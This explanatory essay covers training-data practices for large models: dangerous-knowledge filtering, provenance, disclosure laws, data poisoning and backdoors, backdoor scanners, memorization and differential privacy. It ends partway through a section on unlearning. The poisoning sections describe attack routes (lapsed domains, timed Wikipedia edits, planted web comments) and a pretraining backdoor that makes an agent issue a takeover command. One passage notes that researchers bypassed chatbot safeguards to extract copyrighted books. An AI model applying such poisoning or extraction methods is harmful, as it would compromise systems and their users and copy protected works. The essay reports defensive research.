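# Sustainable and safe data practices for training large models

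## How training data are gathered, filtered and recorded

A large language model learns almost everything from its training corpus, a collection of text, code or images. For the largest models, the corpus contains trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. A token is the unit of text a model processes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Because the corpus is too large for people to read, developers use software to choose, clean and document the data, and the model learns from any errors the software leaves in.

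*Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on attacks and defences, lists "sustainable data practices" in its abstract as an open challenge, along with better safety evaluation and stronger defences. Ma and colleagues first posted the survey on 2 February 2025, and the journal *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security* published it on 15 September. Neither the abstract nor the chapter on open challenges defines the phrase. The chapter's four parts cover attack research, evaluation, defence research and collective action, and training data come up mostly in a question about how much of them a model can memorize.

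The reader therefore has to supply a meaning. A reasonable one, which is not taken from the survey, sets four tests: the developer can trust the data, the data do not expose people's private information, the use is lawful, and the supply can last. These tests can conflict. For example, openly licensed text does well on lawfulness but may run short.

### From a web page to a training corpus

Suppose a college teacher posts notes on how influenza spreads among birds. The notes enter a corpus when a crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, reaches the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that regularly releases snapshots of billions of pages, while others run their own crawlers. A crawler misses most material behind a login or a paywall. Its copy also doesn't update when the page changes, so if the teacher corrects a mistake a week later,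 the snapshot still contains the mistake.

Text extraction then strips out menus, adverts and page code, but it often mangles tables and formulas. It also tends to discard the foot of the page, where authors usually put their name and the terms of use.

The next filters are fast but crude. One estimates the main language of each page, and others drop pages that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols. Such rules can remove too much. C4, a corpus that Google researchers built in 2019, excluded any page containing even one word from a list of obscene terms, and Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that this disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Language filters can remove too little, because they classify each page as a whole and let through short passages in other languages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with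 token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from short phrases inside English documents. Removing the pages about a subject may likewise fail to keep a model from learning about it.

A quality classifier, itself a small trained model, scores what remains. To build the corpus FineWeb-Edu, researchers at Hugging Face had a language model grade sample pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the grades, and used it to keep about 1.3 trillion of some 15 trillion tokens. The bird-flu notes would probably pass, but a forum thread in which a farmer describes a sick flock might not. This filtering changes what a model learns. Rathi and Radford used FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on biomedical tests after training on the ordinary version of FineWeb. But the classifier scores how a page reads, not whether it is true, so a well-written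 falsehood can pass, including one that somebody planted on purpose.

Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical copies of a text, usually by comparing overlapping runs of words. It can detect a mirror site's copy of a teacher's notes, but it misses paraphrases and translations. It also reduces how much text a model can later reproduce word for word.

Developers then mix the sources, deciding how much web text, code, science and reference material to train the model on, and how often. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, followed a common approach, using 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text and then 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialist material. Mixing doesn't remove any source outright, but a source with a tiny weight makes up almost none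 of the training data.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across this whole mixture. Post-training then uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. By the time post-training starts, the model has already learned from whatever the filters missed. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes how toxic and private material from the web passes into a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, in this way. Post-training can teach a model to refuse a question, but it is much less effective at removing the information the model would use to answer it.

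### Removing dangerous knowledge

That difficulty is the main argument for filtering before pretraining. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and fine-tune them (train them further on text they choose). O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning had consistently undone earlier safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to train a model that never learned the biology relevant to weapons. As a proxy for weapons knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and viral engineering, whose answers are harmless in themselves. Their full filter has two stages. First, a text search passed every document containing fewer than two terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. This cleared about 92% of the pretraining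 corpus with very little computation. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then judged the rest, using 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. A teacher's notes, for example, would be removed if they contained "pathogen" and one other listed term. The filtered models still showed no visible loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

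On questions about dangerous topics, the filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately. The results on ordinary multiple choice were less clear, partly because a model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer. After O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, filtering still lowered the score, though by less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

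Filtering was clearly more durable than post-training safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as those with post-training safeguards. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. An attacker with a bigger budget could presumably fine-tune further. The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training the unfiltered one once it answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly.

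In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported a more modest result when they tried to filter out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every document with a small classifier, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained a new model on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing yields 25%, so the model lost a third of its margin above chance. General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant decline, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

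A model that starts at 33.7% has little dangerous knowledge to lose, so this result is weak evidence about models that have a lot of it. Chen and colleagues also left the study of resistance to later fine-tuning for future work. I think their most instructive finding is a failure.

A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier on the labelled test documents, but adding it as a second check worsened the results, and the filtered model's weapons score rose slightly. Language models had written the test documents, which apparently differ from real web pages.

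Both studies removed whole documents. This discards useful text when only two sentences are dangerous, and it can miss those sentences when the rest of the page is about something else. Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, which is closely related. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token. With either version, the model would still learn from the lines on migration in the bird-flu notes, but not from those on disease.

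Researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computation a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered model. When placeholders replaced the filtered text, it needed about one 7,000th of the computation used to train the largest filtered model. When whole documents were filtered out, it needed about one 30th. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened with size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in other subjects.

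Rathi and Radford then tried to restore the models' medical knowledge by fine-tuning. The model with placeholders needed 13 times as much text to recover as a model that had gone through unlearning, a post-training method meant to erase knowledge. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. Their models are far smaller than commercial ones, though, and nobody has shown that a factor of 7,000 carries over to a real weapons subject, where forbidden and useful knowledge may be harder to separate.

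After refusal training, the models with placeholders declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. This contradicts an old worry that a model ignorant of a subject can't recognize it well enough to refuse. Rathi and Radford suggest that, to refuse, the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The same filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not expect them to follow different rules for different branches.

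*Safety Pretraining*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, describes a method that changes harmful text more than it deletes it. A classifier sorts web data into safe and unsafe, and a model rewrites unsafe passages in a safer framing. The developers add synthetic examples of refusals with the moral reasons for them, and mark remaining harmful text with a special tag that helps steer the finished model away from it. The success rate of attacks on standard safety tests fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks. These tests measure how often a model produces harmful output, so they don't show whether it still has harmful knowledge that fine-tuning could bring out.

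Filtering training data probably works better against dangerous abilities that depend on particular facts, such as facts about viruses, than against those that depend on general skills. Breaking into software, for example, draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, which developers want models to keep.

Even for facts, the main limit of filtering is that a model can use removed knowledge if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and asked filtered models each question with and without the abstract. The models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody with a search tool that finds such text could read it without the model's help. This is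 fair for easily found facts, but less reassuring if the model can piece together scattered papers that the reader could not.

It is unclear how much the leading developers filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several mention filtering, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman, who worked on the study, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies keep pretraining details quiet for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. OpenAI did say that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from its open-weight model.

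### Provenance and permission

Outsiders could check such statements if developers kept and shared good records. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who made it, under what terms, and what has been done to it since. For the teacher's notes, a useful record would include the page's address, the date it was copied, its author and licence, any request not to crawl it, the version of each filter it passed through, and whether a person or a model wrote the text. A developer could then find the page again if the teacher objected or the notes turned out to be false.

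Scraped text rarely comes with a record of its source or terms of use. Most pages state no machine-readable terms, and extraction may discard whatever terms they do state. Text is also copied from site to site without its source. Licence records are unreliable even for curated collections. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often misstated it for others.

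Site owners can object to crawling with robots.txt, a small file listing the parts of a site that crawlers should not visit. The convention dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary. Its use against AI crawlers rose sharply after 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year, sites had closed off at least 5% of all tokens in C4 and at least 28% of those from its most actively maintained sources.

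Crawlers vary in how well they comply with robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that bots complied less with stricter instructions and that some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get around such blocks, which Perplexity disputed. Even full compliance would solve only part of the problem. The site's operator controls the file, so the teacher may have no say over it, and it does not affect older snapshots or copies elsewhere.

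Developers can also start from text whose authors have already given permission. Kandpal and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, books and government documents. They left out sources where they suspected that someone other than the owner had attached the licence. Two 7-billion-parameter models, trained on one and two trillion tokens of this text, performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation.

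This result disproves the claim that a competent model needs unlicensed text, but it does not show that a leading model can do without it. The Llama models date from 2023, and newer models of the same size had trained on many times more text and did better. The longer training run also had to repeat material, an early sign of the supply problem.

### Disclosure laws

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content and to adopt a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover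 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act would not postpone these duties.

Providers use the Commission's summary template to list the main datasets, the crawlers used and the period of collection. For scraped text, a large provider must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. The teacher might learn from the summary that the college's site was in the corpus, but not whether their page was included.

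California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, stating among other things where the data came from, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a model wrote or rewrote. The statute sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law days before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets and would violate the company's right to free speech.

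## Poisoned web data and backdoors

A published list of datasets does not show whether anyone has tampered with them. Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The change may be general, such as favouring one brand, or it may be a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger.

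### How planted material gets in

Much early research assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider with little money could do it.

Some image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the pictures afresh. If one of the listed domain names lapses, a stranger can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. They bought some lapsed domains, served nothing from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation, altering 1,000 images (0.00025% of LAION-400M)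 made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Attackers could also poison Wikipedia data, which developers take from periodic snapshots. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could change an article just before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing anything, that well-timed changes to 6.5% of English articles could have ended up in a snapshot. Bans and limits on editing would lower that figure in practice. Many smaller Wikipedias were more exposed, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages studied.

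One proposed defence for image lists is to publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that downloaders can discard any file that no longer matches. Six datasets adopted this, but it discards a lot of data. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the others. For Wikipedia, the proposed defences are to copy articles in random order or to hold each snapshot back so that editors have time to catch bad edits. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share they catch from 50% to 90%. Neither approach works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors.

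### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the corpus. This made large models look safe, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, more than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

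Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Larger models generally trained on more text, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

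Souly and colleagues also found that, in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The backdoor in these experiments made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

The pretraining result has limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training. They also tested a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. Its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but further training on clean text slowly weakened it. In both cases, the researchers put the poisoned examples directly into the training data, bypassing any filter that might have removed them.

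### Whether planted comments survive curation

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how often a comment planted on someone else's web page would reach a training corpus. To avoid harming real sites, they took pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with planted ones, and ran the altered pages through the published filters used to build the Dolma 3 corpus.

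About 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained them passed the filters. Together, these rates give 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of pages. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so comments appear to give attackers access to more of the training data than Wikipedia does.

That comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of a finished corpus. The 3.4% also includes pages where commenters need an account. In a related count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of pages with comments had forms open to anyone. Counting only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03%.

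At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But their planted comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them contain about a thirtieth as much text as the 250 documents in Souly's experiment. It is unknown whether so little text would create a backdoor.

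Advertisements failed as a route for poisoning web data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts, because adverts load separately from the page that the crawler copies.

Some developers now have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This removes most poison that looks unnatural but keeps most of the propaganda. After rewriting, gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues planted survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

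Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on such claims. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. When the claims made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model favoured the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Post-training on clean data narrowed the gap, with rates of 54.0% and 51.3%.

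### Backdoors that survive post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that not all poison fades in the same way. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This post-training had three stages: worked examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would give an attacker control of the machine.

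In the main experiment, poisoned data made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. The trigger was ordinary-looking text that a user's own request might contain, so the attacker would not need to plant anything once the agent was in use. Hu and colleagues gave each finished agent 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 requests containing the trigger.

| Parameters | Requests with at least one success in 32 attempts | Range over three training runs | Success per single attempt |
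|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

Success over 32 attempts is a suitable measure for an attacker who needs only one success among many users. The risk to one user making one request is closer to the figure in the last column, which is still about one in two for the largest model. When the trigger was a rare string, success over 32 attempts at 4 billion parameters fell to 10.5%.

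These results took far more poison than Souly's. A tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 of the short documents that Hu and colleagues used. They also tested a dose of 0.0005%, which came to about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, close to Souly's 420,000 tokens. At that dose, in a single training run with the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests in 32 attempts. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at every model size tested, though those documents contained only about 50,000 tokens. Souly's 250 documents are therefore not a general threshold. Planting an action that survives the training that turns a model into an agent takes more poison than planting gibberish in a pretrained model.

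Ordinary tests would not have caught the backdoor. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. On a standard set of command-line tasks, the finished agents never issued the attacker's command. A test can reveal the harmful behaviour only if it happens to include the trigger, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

In a smaller study, *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two models to sort security alerts, using training data in which one user's malicious alerts were mislabelled as benign. Both models scored 82.7% on the ordinary test, up from under 20% before fine-tuning, yet classified every malicious alert from that user as benign. But about 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, so a model that approved everything would have scored about the same.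 The result may therefore be stronger evidence of a poor test than of a precise backdoor.

### Do larger models keep more poison or less?

The two 2026 experiments seem to conflict on the effect of model size. In Graf's experiment, at a 0.1% poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the brand preference after post-training and the largest kept about 14%. In Hu's, the backdoor in the finished agent grew stronger with model size.

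The amount of poison doesn't explain this. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on proportionally more text, so their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet it kept a smaller share of the effect. Hu and colleagues trained every size on the same 100 billion tokens in their main experiment. The difference in model sizes between the two teams doesn't fully explain it either, because their ranges overlap between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters.

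The measures explain more of why the two studies' results differ. Graf and colleagues measured the same preference before and after post-training, so their figures show the share retained. Hu's percentages show how strong the backdoor was after post-training, not how much of it survived. The backdoor seldom showed before post-training, when the models had not yet learned the conversation format. It emerged when they learned from worked examples, and the later stages barely changed it at 4 billion parameters.

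The two attacks also try to instill different behaviors. A brand preference is a slight shift in probabilities that any general retraining might weaken, whereas the backdoor ties one fixed command to one kind of input. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining such a rare association through post-training. That is plausible, but nobody has planted both kinds of poison in the same models.

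Hu's trend is also less steady at lower doses. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, single runs gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% at the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. Each model in these runs trained on a corpus suited to its size. The evidence supports a specific worry about fixed commands with ordinary-looking triggers, but not yet a general rule that larger models are easier to poison.

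### Protecting the data and cleaning the model

Hashes can prove that a file has not changed since somebody first recorded it. They do nothing about poison that was already there.

Quality filters remove many poisoned pages, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. In Graf's pipeline, 7.2% of pages with their natural comments passed the filters, close to the 5.5% pass rate for pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, marking down pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time. All three need better provenance records than most corpora have. Even with these measures, a filter would have to catch nearly all of Hu's most effective poison, which read like ordinary technical prose. Model-written data pose a further problem because they can carry traits that are invisible in the text.

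Training on clean data does not reliably remove the effects of poisoning. It removed most of the brand preference in Graf's study and gradually weakened the language switch in Souly's, but it left the largest agents in Hu's almost fully compromised. Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors, had already found that standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors and that training against adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

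Methods built to remove backdoors do better in their own tests. *BackFlush* (2026) reports cutting the success rate of several types of trigger from 95–99% to under 1% while keeping the model's text fluent. Those triggers were typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a trigger that looks like normal input.

### Scanning finished models

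Anyone who downloads someone else's model can't inspect its training data and has to examine the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft to do this. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training data, so the scanner prompts the model with the markers that normally come just before a user's message, samples 510 outputs under different settings, and looks for strings that recur. It then tests each string for signs that it is a trigger. When a trigger is in the prompt, the model's attention to it becomes largely separate from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ sharply from those it gives without the trigger.

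An exact match is often unnecessary because part of a trigger can set off the behaviour. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of the attacker's aim. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false-alarm rate matters most when screening a public collection. Suppose one model in 1,000 carries a backdoor. A scanner that caught 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged only 1% of clean ones would still produce about eleven false alarms for every backdoor it found.

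The scanner also works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by a topic and a tone instead of a set phrase. Of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The sampling method was simpler than Microsoft's, but the result suggests that some backdoors leak very little.

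*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another detector, which compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in clean models. In one set of tests, it flagged all 50 backdoored models, but also two of six clean ones, both trained with unusually small steps. A correction removed both false alarms, but it was a response to those errors, so it still needs testing on new models. An attacker who knew the method could also try to evade it.

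Detection is much weaker when the weights are secret. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed models' outputs back to them as new prompts. The method found a trigger in 2.16% of iterations on backdoored models and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of iterations on clean ones. At those rates, a tester needs about 46 iterations on average to find a trigger, and running 46 iterations on a clean model would raise a false alarm roughly 8% of the time.

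Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether a scanner can work without knowing what the attacker wants. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that it can't, at least against a good backdoor. Models already contain countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with an instruction to do so, and a scanner that doesn't know the attacker's goal will flag them by mistake. Microsoft's scanner did find backdoors without knowing the attacker's goal, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. But the researchers who planted those backdoors weren't trying to defeat the scanner.

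*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position. It provides about 800 backdoored models for testing defenders who have the weights and know which behaviour to worry about, but have no training data and no trusted clean model for comparison. This seems a fair description of a company deciding whether to use a downloaded model. Hu and colleagues favour limiting what an agent may do and checking risky commands before they run, which can contain the damage even when nobody has found the trigger.

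### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison two image datasets. They searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In the smaller dataset, one domain met both criteria, and it was serving advertisements. In the larger dataset, they found no evidence of an attack. Their data end in 2022, and the search covered only this method of poisoning.

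In the best-known later case, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian propaganda network of sites called Pravda about a third of the time. Several cited the network's articles as sources, which suggests that they found the claims through web search while answering. This is evidence of a large-scale attempt to influence chatbots, but it does not establish that training on the articles changed any model.

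## Memorized text, privacy and copyright

Microsoft's backdoor scanner works because models memorize some of their training data, meaning that they store text in a way that lets someone reproduce it. This text may be a planted trigger, but it may also be a phone number or a novel. Data protection authorities therefore ask whether a model holds personal data, and courts ask whether it holds or produces copies of protected works.

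### Why models memorize some texts

Each time a passage comes up in pretraining, training adjusts the model's parameters to make it slightly more probable. A single pass over the teacher's bird-flu notes mostly strengthens patterns that the notes share with other text, such as grammar and common facts about influenza. If fifty sites carry the notes, fifty adjustments favour the same exact wording. A larger model has more parameters, so it can fit that wording more easily without getting worse at predicting other text.

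Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduced more of their training text as model size and the number of copies of a passage in the training data grew. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the corpus about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

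Deduplication helps for the same reason. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, reported that deduplication cut the rate at which models produced memorized text about tenfold. But deduplication software may miss text from a famous novel that is repeated in quotations, reviews and differently formatted editions.

### Extracting books

Extraction means getting a model to output specific text from its training data. Most models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a passage on one attempt but not on the next. If one attempt produces it with probability p, then n independent attempts produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, 693 attempts give a 50% chance, and about 2,300 give a 90% chance.

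Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for 14 models and 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each window and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of those 50 tokens, so the calculation needs no repeated sampling.

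A passage counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, a model has to give the correct token a probability of about 87% fifty times in a row. Text that a model has not memorized is almost never that predictable.

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few titles, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it had memorized almost entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

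Companies that sell access to a model without releasing its weights can add refusals and output filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025 by supplying the opening of a book and repeatedly asking for more. Counting only long, nearly exact passages, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but a plain request was enough for Gemini and Grok.

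These figures can't be used to rank the four systems because the settings differed. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama had memorized heavily, yet most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single training record can change the trained model. It requires that

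Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

M is the randomized training procedure, and D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record. S is any set of possible results, such as all models that would complete a certain phone number. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. The inequality must hold for every S and every such pair of datasets, in both directions.

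*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model that was pretrained entirely with differential privacy, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At each training step, the software computed each record's effect on the parameters separately, capped it, and added random noise to the combined result. Each step used about 518,000 records to keep the noise small relative to their combined effect.

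An ε of 2 allows a ratio of e², or about 7.4. Suppose a model trained without a secret number would produce it with a probability of one in a billion. Adding one training record that contains the number could raise that probability to at most about 7.5 in a billion, which is strong protection against extraction. The protection is weaker against someone trying to find out whether a record was in the training data. Starting from even odds, that person could in principle become 88% sure, though real attacks usually fall well short of this limit.

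In VaultGemma's guarantee, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. The model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences, as Sinha and McKenna (2025) explained in Google's announcement. The permitted ratio grows to e^(kε) for k copies. With five copies it is e^10, or about 22,000, which is a very weak limit. If the teacher's phone number appears on every handout, the guarantee protects it very little. Google's data mixture included some documents up to seven times, and each repeat counted as a separate record.

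Two tests of VaultGemma gave very different results for this reason. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested about a million samples spread evenly across the training data and detected no memorization. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose about 14,500 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public corpus. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained with a similar recipe but without the privacy protection, completed 10.9%. That model is twice as large, so size may explain some of the gap.

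With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose only to 9.8%. If every passage had a 7.6% chance of being reproduced on each attempt, the formula above would give about 33%. The model therefore seems to reproduce a few passages nearly every time and most of the others almost never.

Privacy protection made VaultGemma much less capable. It correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without the protection, answered 39.8%. Google compares VaultGemma's overall ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma was also less accurate when writing about science, with an average factual score of 39.5% against 50.4%. Gemma 3 had a newer training recipe, so privacy probably doesn't account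 for the whole difference.

Developers can save money by applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning, but this protects only the fine-tuning data, not text the model memorized in pretraining.

### Removing text after training

The surest way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is too expensive for every request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model, typically by training it to give the unwanted text a low probability while preserving its other abilities. They can stop a model from reproducing a passage in response to ordinary prompts.

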